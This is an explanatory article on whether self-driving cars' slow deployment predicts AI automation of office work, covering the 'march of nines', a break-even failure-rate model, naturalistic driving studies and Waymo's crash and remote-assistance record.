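# Error tolerance in comparisons between self-driving cars and AI knowledge work

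## The argument that driving is held to a stricter standard than office work

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car. In supervised driving, a person at the wheel watches the road and must take over when the software errs. Engineers call it a disengagement when the person takes over or the software hands back control. In driverless operation, nobody in the car is responsible for correcting the software. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads by 1986, but driverless taxi services, the best known of which is Alphabet's Waymo, opened to the public only in the 2020s. Forecasters often use that interval to estimate how fast general AI systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, will take over programming, writing and research.

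A common objection is that a driving mistake can kill within seconds, while a colleague can often find the mistake in a report before anyone relies on it. On this view, driving and office work differ in error tolerance, which is how much error a system can make in a particular use and still be worth using. Error tolerance depends on the setting as well as the task. A program that drafts contracts can make more mistakes if a lawyer reads each draft than if the client signs it unread.

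The objection is older than the current generation of AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Four Management Lessons From Self-Driving Cars* argued that automatic drafting of documents needs fewer technical advances than driving and "entails less risk". The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the case in more detail after losing a series of bets, placed from 2016 on, that self-driving taxis would serve ten US cities by July 2023. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), he observed that most minutes of driving are easy and that the job consists largely of not failing in the rare hard ones. Software engineers write tests and can rethink their code, so he saw little reason to expect reliability to hold back programming as much as it held back cars. He also concluded, in favour of the comparison, that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it looks from outside a field.

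### The march of nines

The best-known recent statement of the opposite view comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken a decade to get from good demonstrations to cars on the road. Karpathy recalled that a Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly in about 2014, and that he thought then the product was close. He explained that some tasks have a wide gap between demonstration and product, especially where failure has serious consequences, and that crossing the gap is a "march of nines".

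A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, at 99% it has two and at 99.9% three. Karpathy claims that every nine takes the same amount of work. Total effort would then be proportional to −log₁₀(p), where p is the failure rate, and would grow without limit as p approaches zero. He estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there and said that more remained.

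The programmer and trainer Jason Gorman applies the same reasoning to AI coding in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026). He says that getting from 90% to 99% reliability is as hard as getting to 90% was, and that the step to 99.9% is as hard again. If reaching 90% took N years, each further nine would take roughly another N years. According to Gorman, people usually make the mistake of assuming that the last 10% will take a tenth of N. Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, had already described each further nine as typically "another unit of engineering effort". These are practitioners' rough estimates based on their judgement, so the claim that each nine takes the same effort is a rule of thumb.

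A count of nines also means little without a unit. Reliability is the share of attempts, miles or hours without a failure of a stated kind, and the same system can look good or bad depending on which of these its makers choose. VentureBeat notes that failures compound in office workflows, where one request may go through interpretation, retrieval, planning, a call to another program, validation, formatting and logging. If each of those seven steps works 90% of the time and nothing corrects an error, the whole workflow succeeds 48% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 93% of the time. For AI systems, researchers often report a time horizon instead, which is the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it.

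Karpathy distinguishes "vibe coding", where someone describes a program in ordinary language and accepts what the AI produces, from production software, which customers depend on. In his view, mistakes in vibe coding do little harm, but failures in production software can be very harmful, as they can in driving. One error can open a security hole and leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. He called the possible harm "almost unbounded".

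Patel put the standard objection to Karpathy, saying that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles or every seven years, and that a coding agent that had to go seven years without one would be much harder to release. (The two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, far more than an ordinary motorist.) He then raised a problem with his own objection, which is that an AI agent produces code continuously and may get through seven years' worth of output in very little time. An agent fifty times as fast as a person would do so in about seven weeks, so at the human error rate it would make a serious error every seven weeks. Karpathy added that software engineering is much broader than driving, which he called one of thousands of things that people do.

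Robert Brunner, a professor at the University of Illinois's Gies College of Business, starts from the same history but reaches a different view of office work. In *Who's Gonna Drive You Home?*, Brunner (2026) writes that near-total reliability is "non-negotiable" in driving, whereas an organisation can get much of the value of AI in white-collar work while people continue to review, approve and step in. In his account, the tolerance for error depends on those people staying involved. He does not conclude that AI will soon replace office workers, because replacing someone means handling the exceptions too, and he expects progress on the last few percent to be as slow as it was for cars. His example is radiology, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training specialists. Demand for radiologists has since risen, and many of them use AI.

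In the October interview, Karpathy said that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. By December he was leaving about 80% of his coding to them, up from 20% in November, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still advised anyone whose code matters to "watch them like a hawk", because the mistakes had become subtle conceptual errors. In May 2026, The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"* reported that Karpathy found the agents' code bloated and brittle, though it worked. This is only one expert's experience, but it suggests that agents can be worth using well before they can be left unsupervised, as Brunner's argument requires. It does not affect Karpathy's point about unreviewed production code.

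### The confound and its two claims

Self-driving cars took a long time to go from demonstration to service. Forecasters attribute this delay to the general difficulty of making AI dependable, which would also affect programming. But driving also tolerates fewer errors than most office work. This difference is a possible confound, because it could explain the delay instead. If it does, the delay is weak evidence about office work.

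The objection contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that because driving tolerates fewer errors, a car needed a lower failure rate than a drafting tool before anyone could sensibly release it. The second is that this low tolerance explains driving's slow progress. On this view, cars could do most of the job early on, and their makers spent the remaining years adding reliability that an office tool could do without. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. If the cars of 2015 could not recognise a man waving traffic around roadworks, a more lenient standard would not have brought the service forward by much.

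Karpathy's ride in 2014 is weak evidence for the claim about the delay. It suggests that the car had basic competence on at least one route a decade before wide service, but a single ride reveals little about how often a car fails. A car that fails once every 200 miles will complete a 20-mile ride without incident about nine times in ten, so a passenger on such a ride cannot tell it from a car that fails once every million miles.

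Patel suggested several other explanations for the delay. One was that much of the time went into perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so moving AI into a new occupation would resemble taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy questioned how much of this the models really provide, given their remaining gaps. Patel also pointed to speed and cost. A car must react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run, and a commenter on Christiano's essay noted that Tesla's has to fit on a single chip with a small power budget. Each additional robotaxi requires a whole vehicle, while another session with a language model costs little. Karpathy conceded most of this, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He added law, insurance and public acceptance to the list, and argued that Waymo was still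 uneconomical and relied on staff at remote centres. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that Waymo already "works great" and that the economics would follow.

Some of these rival explanations partly depend on error tolerance. Fast reactions matter because a car cannot stop in the middle of a junction to reconsider, and a late decision there does harm. Robotaxis are expensive partly because they use many sensors and remote staff to prevent or correct failures. The argument from perception depends less on error tolerance, because a car that cannot make sense of a scene is of little use at any standard of safety.

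A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the harm an error does. Commenters on Christiano's essay discussed a case close to this, Starship's small delivery robots, which travel along pavements at low speed. The company had reported 100,000 deliveries by August 2019 and more than 2.5 million by January 2022. By Christiano's reckoning, 2022 was also the year Waymo's service in Phoenix became the first that might count towards his ten cities. That fits the idea that tolerance for errors determines how quickly systems are deployed. But travelling slowly on a quiet pavement is also an easier task, so this comparison is confounded too.

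### The break-even failure rate

How much error a use can bear is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the system fails at a task, and V the value of a success. Someone reviews each piece of work at a cost K, which the user pays whether or not the review finds anything. The catch rate d is the share of errors that review, tests or a supervisor find before they do harm, and each caught error costs R to deal with. The remaining share, 1 − d, consists of escaped errors, which get past every check and take effect at a cost of L each. The expected gain from one task is then

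(1 − p)V − K − pdR − p(1 − d)L.

Use pays when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives

p < (V − K) / (V + dR + (1 − d)L).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate, the rate at which expected benefit equals expected cost. Three cases show its range. The figures for code and the $1 value of a mile are illustrative. The loss in the driving case is the dollar value the US government assigns to a death.

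| Case | V | K | d | R | L | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, moderate damage | $100 | $20 | 0.9 | $30 | $5,000 | 12.8% of tasks |
| Code, severe damage | $100 | $20 | 0.9 | $30 | $5 million | 0.016% of tasks |
| One driven mile | $1 | $0 | 0 | none | $14.2 million | one death per 14.2 million miles |

In the moderate case the numerator is $80 and the denominator is $100 + $27 + $500, so a tool that fails one time in eight is still just worth having. Raising L to $5 million increases the denominator to about $500,000, and the tool may then fail only once in about 6,250 tasks. The programmer, the task and the reviewer are the same in both cases, but the second requires almost three more nines of reliability. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, two or three nines in five years, those would take between five and seven years. Low error tolerance could therefore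 explain a long delay if nines take as long to achieve in coding as in driving, which nobody has established.

Review changes the result considerably. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. Without that review, K and d are both zero and the moderate case breaks even at 2.0% instead of 12.8%. When L is very large, the formula approaches (V − K) / ((1 − d)L), and raising the catch rate d from 90% to 99% helps almost as much as adding a nine to the AI system's reliability. Reviewers can therefore supply some of the nines in office work, but no reviewer can undo a collision for a passenger in a driverless car.

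*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model with similar parts, shows that small changes in ability can abruptly switch a worker between doing a task unaided, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks. The formula here produces the same switches. Review saves pd(L − R) per task and costs K, so it is worthwhile only when p is above K / (d(L − R)), which is 0.45% with the moderate figures. Below that rate, the user does best to use the tool without checking its work. Between 0.45% and 12.8%, the tool is worth using with checks, and above 12.8% it is not worth using. In that paper's model, the worker redoes whatever the check catches. If the redone work keeps its full value, the moderate case breaks even at 14.9% instead of 12.8%.

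Checking can also become too expensive. Once K reaches V, using a system with review brings no net gain, even if the system makes no errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI first caught on in chatbots and image generation because people can judge their output with almost no effort. It predicts that firms will deploy unverified work as agents take on longer tasks, because checking those tasks takes more time from scarce experts while the cost of automation keeps falling.

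The formula also limits Karpathy's argument from catastrophe. L is the average loss over all escaped errors, so a terrible outcome counts in proportion to its frequency. If 999 escaped errors in 1,000 cost $5,000 each and the last costs $5 million, the average is about $10,000 and the tool breaks even at 7.1%, much nearer the moderate case than the severe one. Disasters would have to be fairly common among escaped errors, or larger still, for production code to approach driving. The average is hard to know in advance, though, because some escaped errors are latent and do no visible harm until later. A security hole may remain in a program for years before an attacker finds it. The calculation also assumes that d is the same for all errors, but the subtle mistakes Karpathy describes may be both the most costly and the most likely to escape.

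### Why break-even does not set the bar for driving

The $14.2 million in the driving case is the value of a statistical life, which is a price on small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives that amount for analyses with a base year of 2025. If a mile is worth $1, the limit is one death per 14.2 million miles. Human drivers in the United States go several times as far for each death, so the limit is looser than their record, though counting injuries and damage would tighten it.

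Break-even arithmetic compares using the system with leaving the task undone. In practice the car replaces a driver who also makes mistakes. Let h be the human death rate per mile and S the saving per mile from doing without the driver. Replacement then pays when

p < h + S/L.

If self-driving cars offer no saving, they have to match the safety record of human drivers. Any saving permits more deaths than that, and a saving of $1 a mile would justify one additional death per 14.2 million miles. At these values, a cost-benefit test alone would have allowed much worse cars onto the road. No company or regulator defends robotaxis this way, and the standard Waymo claims to meet is a better record than that of human drivers.

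Driving is held to a stricter standard partly because people judge machines more harshly than humans. *It's easier to forgive a human than a robot* argues that being as good as a human "isn't good enough for a robot". US road crashes killed 42,795 people in 2022, and a technology that cut deaths by a quarter would save more than 10,000 lives a year, but the essay argues that the public probably would not accept the remaining deaths on those grounds. Brunner makes a similar comparison with learner drivers, whose accidents do not prompt the scrutiny and regulatory review that follow an accident with an autonomous car. Crashes can also hurt pedestrians, who have no share in the dollar of value that the passenger gains, yet the formula combines the harm and the gain as if both went to one person.

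A strict standard can also apply to office work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls the cost of checking an agent's work a "reliability premium", which critical tasks justify but routine ones may not. Because competing agents could win business by skipping expensive checks, the paper proposes compulsory verification for certain kinds of work, including financial transactions and the handling of health data.

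## How often human drivers err and how often they crash

Road deaths are rare relative to the distance people drive. In the first half of 2026, US traffic crashes killed an estimated 16,750 people, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles driven, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). That is one death per 98 million miles. At an assumed average of 30 mph for mixed driving, it is one death per 3.3 million hours, which would take someone driving 2,000 hours a year more than 1,600 years.

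The full-year rate for 2026 will probably be higher, because in recent years the second half has been deadlier than the first. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and the annual rate since 2014 has ranged from 1.08 to 1.38. The agency counts anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash, including pedestrians, and its figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections. The gap between the best and worst years since 2014 amounts to thousands of lives but only about a tenth of a nine on a scale of nines, so one death per 100 million miles is close enough for the argument that follows.

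### One fatal failure in ten billion decisions

Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* used this death rate to explain why self-driving cars lagged behind other uses of machine learning. She argued that the usual tests of AI models measure average performance, while a car has to match people at their worst. Taking one death per 100 million miles and assuming 100 decisions per mile, she multiplied the two:

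10⁸ miles × 10² decisions per mile = 10¹⁰ decisions.

One fatal failure in ten billion decisions is a reliability of 99.99999999%, or ten nines. The post has one nine too many. For comparison, she cited the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whose text-generation models had reached about 99.997%, or roughly one failure in 33,000. On these figures, human drivers failed about five orders of magnitude less often.

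Vance called her numbers rough and listed several things a critic could dispute, including how often a very bad decision would be fatal. That rate matters because even if only one decision in ten billion ends in a death, drivers may choose wrongly far more often. A commenter on Vance's post replied that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. The commenter said they make many more decisions than that, and most of the wrong ones "can easily be corrected" by another decision. Another commenter said that a driver who sees something puzzling ahead slows down just in case, and can stay safe without working out what it is.

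Other replies gave some of the credit to the people who design roads and vehicles. One commenter said that joysticks allow more precise steering than steering wheels, but that people testing them crashed more because it was too easy to give an extreme input. The commenter cited no source, but engineers do choose controls and lane widths so that a fairly large deviation does no harm. The setting clearly affects the death rate. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA projected 1.60 deaths per 100 million miles in Mississippi and 0.47 in Minnesota, and differences in driver skill probably don't explain the whole gap.

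The disagreement is easier to see if the death rate is split into factors:

deaths per decision = e × u × s.

Here e is the probability that a decision leads to a hazard, u is the share of hazards that end in a crash, and s is the number of deaths per crash. Vance estimates only their product, at 10⁻¹⁰. If the commenters are right, e is much larger than 10⁻¹⁰, and multiplying by u and s brings the product down.

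### What instrumented cars recorded

Researchers can estimate e and u by putting cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars and letting them drive as usual. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) reported the first large study of this kind. A team at Virginia Tech equipped 100 cars, 78 of them owned by participants, with five video channels, radar and motion sensors. The 241 drivers received no special instructions and had no experimenter in the car. The team recorded each car for 12 to 13 months, mostly on urban and suburban roads around Washington, DC. Software picked out moments such as hard braking or swerving, and trained analysts watched the video to decide what had happened.

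The cars covered about two million miles, with these results:

| Event | What the analysts counted | Number | Miles per event | Events per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any contact that measurably transferred energy | 82 | 24,400 | 1 |
| Near-crash | A rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits | 761 | 2,600 | 9 |
| Incident | A milder avoiding action, or a very close pass with no reaction | 8,295 | 240 | 101 |

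Thirteen of the 82 crashes lacked complete data. Counting only the 69 that the team could analyse fully, the study recorded 11 near-crashes and 120 incidents per crash. Most of these crashes were minor. Thirty-six of the 69 were low-force contacts or tyre strikes, and only five set off an air bag or injured someone. The police received reports of 15 of the 82 crashes, so there were 51 near-crashes and 553 incidents per police-reported crash.

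Counting all three kinds of event, the drivers had a conflict every 219 miles, or about every seven hours at 30 mph. (Virginia Tech (2006) reported 42,300 hours of data, which implies an average of 47 mph and would make all the times given here more than a third shorter.) About 99% of the conflicts ended without contact. Treated as a catch rate, that is well above the 90% assumed for code review in the break-even examples, but it includes close passes to which nobody reacted, where only the spare room on the road prevented a collision.

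The number of conflicts is an imperfect measure of drivers' errors. It leaves out speeding, tailgating and other lapses that created no immediate hazard, so the true error rate is probably higher. But 766 of the incidents and 70 of the near-crashes were conflicts with a vehicle behind, and in many of those the other driver may have been at fault. The team also recruited extra young and high-mileage drivers to record more crashes. Dingus and colleagues found that near-crashes and ordinary driving often looked almost identical in the sensor data, so people had to judge which was which.

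Some errors are much easier to recover from than others. Conflicts with a vehicle ahead produced 5,783 incidents and 380 near-crashes but only 15 crashes. Single-vehicle conflicts, such as running off the road, produced 191 incidents, 48 near-crashes and 24 crashes, though 18 of those crashes were minor contacts or tyre strikes. A driver closing on moving traffic usually has time to brake, and in all 14 rear-end crashes into a vehicle ahead, that vehicle had stopped. A driver who drifts towards a kerb has little time or room to correct the error.

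Recovery also depends on attention. In almost 80% of crashes, the driver was looking away from the road ahead just before the conflict began. The driver who makes an error usually has to correct it too, so one glance at a phone can both cause the error and delay the correction. A colleague who reviews a document later does not share the writer's lapse of attention, although both may hold the same mistaken belief.

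### Where the ten nines come from

In Vance's calculation, at 100 decisions per mile, the study's rate of one conflict every 219 miles is one in about 22,000 decisions. That is a little over four nines, close to the one in 33,000 that she quoted for Redwood's models. The match is partly a coincidence, because a bad passage of text and a bad driving decision are different units. Still, counting conflicts instead of deaths alone removes a gap of five orders of magnitude.

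The remaining nines come from what happens after the error. One conflict in 111 ended in contact, which adds two nines. About one contact in 5.5 led to a police report, and nationally there was one death in 2024 for every 279 vehicles in police-reported crashes. Multiplying those two figures gives about 1,500 contacts per death, which adds another three nines. The total is roughly nine and a half nines. The study's drivers had police-reported crashes more than twice as often as the average American driver, which explains most of the remaining gap.

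This rough calculation combines a local study from the early 2000s with recent national figures. Its weakest part is Vance's figure of 100 decisions per mile, which nobody has measured. If drivers make ten decisions per mile instead, their own record falls to a little over three nines. The five nines from recovery and from the mildness of most crashes stay the same, because they do not depend on the number of decisions per mile.

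A later study suggests that drivers recover less often. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded more than 3,000 volunteers, aged 16 to 98, over about 50 million miles at six US sites, according to a volume from the National Academies Press. *Crashing Left vs. Right*, an analysis of the data, counts 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes. That is 1.6 near-crashes per crash, compared with nine in the 100-Car study. The analysis does not cover lesser incidents.

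The two studies defined crashes differently. SHRP 2 counted a crash if even one tyre left the road. This wider definition should raise the crash rate, but SHRP 2's rate was lower, at one per 34,000 miles. The main difference is in near-crashes, which happened once every 22,000 miles in SHRP 2 and once every 2,600 in the other study. Heavier traffic around Washington, a riskier group of drivers and different methods of finding events could all have contributed. Together, the studies suggest that drivers avoid contact in between 60% and 90% of serious emergencies. The 99% figure depends on the thousands of milder incidents, so the commenters' reply is strongest for small errors.

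### Choosing the unit of error

Most driving errors are tolerable, but very few crashes are. The error rate per decision is therefore different from the crash rate, though people often confuse them. Patel, for example, gives a figure of one human mistake every 400,000 miles. That is much closer to the interval between police-reported crashes than to the 219 miles between conflicts for the Virginia drivers.

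Even that interval depends on how crashes are counted. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes, and its death count and death rate together imply about 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or one crash per 534,000 miles. Each driver is in a crash more often than that, because many crashes involve two or more vehicles. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, reproduces NHTSA's count of 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, or one per 301,000 miles driven. The Council's own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 23.3 million vehicles, or one per 142,000 miles. The 100-Car study, in which scraping a kerb could count as a crash, found one per 24,400 miles.

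The human crash rate also depends on which drivers are counted. Nearly two-thirds of the drivers in the 100-Car study's breakdown had no crashes, while the 7% with three or four had more than 40% of the total. A commenter on Vance's post objected that national averages include drunk and tired drivers and so set too low a bar for a machine. Another replied that a machine should be compared with the drivers it would replace. For a robotaxi, those are mostly taxi drivers in the cities where it operates, who are probably sober.

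Vance also applied her method to speech. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day. She assumed that roughly one incident a year of an employee shouting racial slurs at a customer reaches the news, and that the true number is ten times higher. To match the staff, a language model would need a failure rate of one in 2.5 billion. That is within a factor of four of her figure for driving, although the failures in driving are deaths. Dividing a few failures by a very large number of ordinary interactions gives a very high reliability figure for almost any job.

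The same thing can happen in a comparison with programming. Imagine a programmer who works 2,000 hours a year and writes 10,000 lines of code. Tests and colleagues find 100 mistakes in it, and one more failure reaches customers. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to reverse the comparison with driving several times (hours of driving are at 30 mph):

| Unit | Driving | Programming | Which looks stricter |
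|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per conflict, or per mistake found in review | 7 | 20 | Programming |
| Decisions per conflict, or lines per mistake found in review | 22,000 | 100 | Driving |
| Hours per contact of any kind, or per failure that reaches customers | 800 | 2,000 | Programming |
| Hours per police-reported crash, or per failure that reaches customers | 10,000 | 2,000 | Driving |

The programmer is the same in every row. Driving looks stricter or laxer depending on whether failures are counted per hour or per decision, and on how severe a collision must be to count. The widest gap comes from comparing finished work with unchecked work. Comparing Vance's one death in ten billion decisions with one mistake in 100 lines of draft code makes driving look 100 million times stricter, but the deaths are the failures that remain after every correction, while nobody has checked the draft code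 yet.

A fairer comparison matches driving conflicts with mistakes in a draft, and crashes with failures in released software. On that basis, a driverless car needs to crash no more often than the people it replaces, which doesn't require ten nines of reliability in each decision. It can make many small errors if it corrects them in time. It is less certain how much the road will help it. One commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents* pointed out that everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes that people tend to make. A wide lane protects a driver who drifts a little, but not a car that mistakes a stationary lorry for open road.

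## Waymo, where no driver is present to correct the car

Nobody in a Waymo robotaxi can take the wheel. If the software misjudges a gap at speed, it has a second or two to correct the mistake, and after that the passengers depend on other road users to avoid a collision. There is therefore less room for error than in supervised driving or office work.

Even so, Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo publishes this comparison with human drivers over the same distance:

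| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Air bag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had 1,023. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the numbers are three and 58. Waymo is about three-quarters of a nine better than the benchmark on injuries and 1.3 nines better on serious injuries, though three more serious crashes would cut the 95% reduction to 90%. The company does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to compare them reliably. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in that distance.

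### The human benchmark

Waymo's analysts build the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo's cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. A collision between two human drivers counts twice in the benchmark, once for each vehicle, because Waymo's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes.

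The analysts raise the human injury-crash rate by almost half to account for the 32% of such crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The air-bag comparison has no such adjustment and still shows an 82% reduction, so the adjustment cannot explain much of the result. Robotaxis also often travel empty and so carry fewer people who could get hurt. The air-bag comparison helps with this problem because air bags open whether or not anyone is inside.

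Waymo chose the method, but its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and other researchers can download the data. The benchmark covers everyone who drives on those streets. Waymo says there are no public data for comparing its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers alone.

### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It uses federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Self-driving car companies then had to report any contact, while human drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and don't report many of those crashes either.

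The researchers reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736 crashes from all companies. They read the account of each crash and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the company name on the car. The answer was yes if an air bag opened, and probably no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on the coding, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

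By this test, 159 of the 736 crashes were reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. Waymo had driven 50 million driverless miles by then, which gives 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on the reporting test. If only the 25 definite cases count, Waymo's rate falls to 0.50 and the reduction grows to 88%. If all 372 of its driverless crashes count, including trivial ones, the rate is 7.4, which is 83% above the human rate for police-reported crashes. That last comparison is unfair to Waymo because the human rate covers only more serious crashes. The 100-Car study also counted minor contacts, and its human drivers had one contact per 24,400 miles, compared with Waymo's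 one per 134,000.

At 30 mph, Waymo's rate of 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles is one every 26,000 hours, and the human rate of 4.06 is one every 8,200 hours. Someone driving 2,000 hours a year would have a reportable crash about every four years, and a Waymo car driving those hours would have one about every thirteen, a difference of half a nine. But the fleet drives far more than any person. By February 2026 it was covering over four million miles a week, enough for about five reportable crashes a week at 1.28 per million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell.

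The advantage varied between cities:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

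The Austin figure is very weak evidence of Waymo's safety there because it is based on only two crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 in the same distance, and Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own count, had 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

The result for San Francisco depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.3 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.7, about five times as high. The allowance for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. The 35% therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage in the city, but nobody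 knows exactly what a human driver's crash rate would be on the same trips.

The Waymo car does not seem to have been at fault in most of these crashes. The researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64, or one crash per five million miles. It was standing still in 28 of the 64. Waymo cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance. Waymo's larger data set has a similar pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, where the driver who fails to stop can easily be the other one.

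### Stopping and asking for help

A driverless car can make many errors safely because it can stop. When the software cannot interpret a scene or find a way through, the car slows to a stop. It can then send a request for information or advice to a remote assistance agent, a person at an operations centre. The software can reject the advice, and it still does the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents respond to requests from the car and do not monitor it continuously. Some US staff could also prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. Waymo told Congress that this had happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

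Stopping for help works well when a lane is blocked or a road closure is confusing. The car can wait while a person looks at the problem, which usually takes a few minutes. In the break-even formula, stopping replaces a possible collision with a small delay, so a system that is often uncertain can still be worth using.

The agents can make mistakes too. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", which led the car to drive past the bus while its stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board,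 the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

Senator Markey's office investigated seven companies' remote operations. It said that all seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that this case casts doubt on the claim. The safety engineer Koopman (2026) argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash figures measure the two together, since the cars had access to remote help over all those miles, so they don't show how safe the cars would be without it.

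Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. At 30 mph, four million miles a week means that about 800 cars are moving at any moment, so the agents could help fewer than one in ten of them at once. That is enough if cars get stuck one at a time, but it is a weakness if many stop together, as could happen when a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights. Stopped cars can also obstruct other people. Baron wrote in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that robotaxis in San Francisco had repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles.

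Remote staff cannot catch an error that takes effect within a second. Waymo reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way on its US connections. At 40 mph, a car travels about 18 feet during the round trip, and farther while the remote agent looks and thinks. At that speed, if the software misjudges where a pedestrian is heading, it must correct the error itself.

A remote agent may not have time to prevent a collision, as happened in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old ran into the road from between two vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says that after the collision a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agency has not determined the cause, and an attentive human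 driver might have hit her too.

Remote help also fails when the software is wrong with high confidence. If it does not recognise a hazard, nothing prompts the car to slow down or request help. In a construction zone, the car can then end up driving at speed among workers and machinery.

### Errors that Waymo found on the road

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, five years after it opened its service in Phoenix. Its co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov described freeway driving as "very easy to learn but very hard to master", and another Waymo engineer noted that collisions are more severe at higher speeds. Stopping in a fast lane is also a much worse fallback than stopping on a city street.

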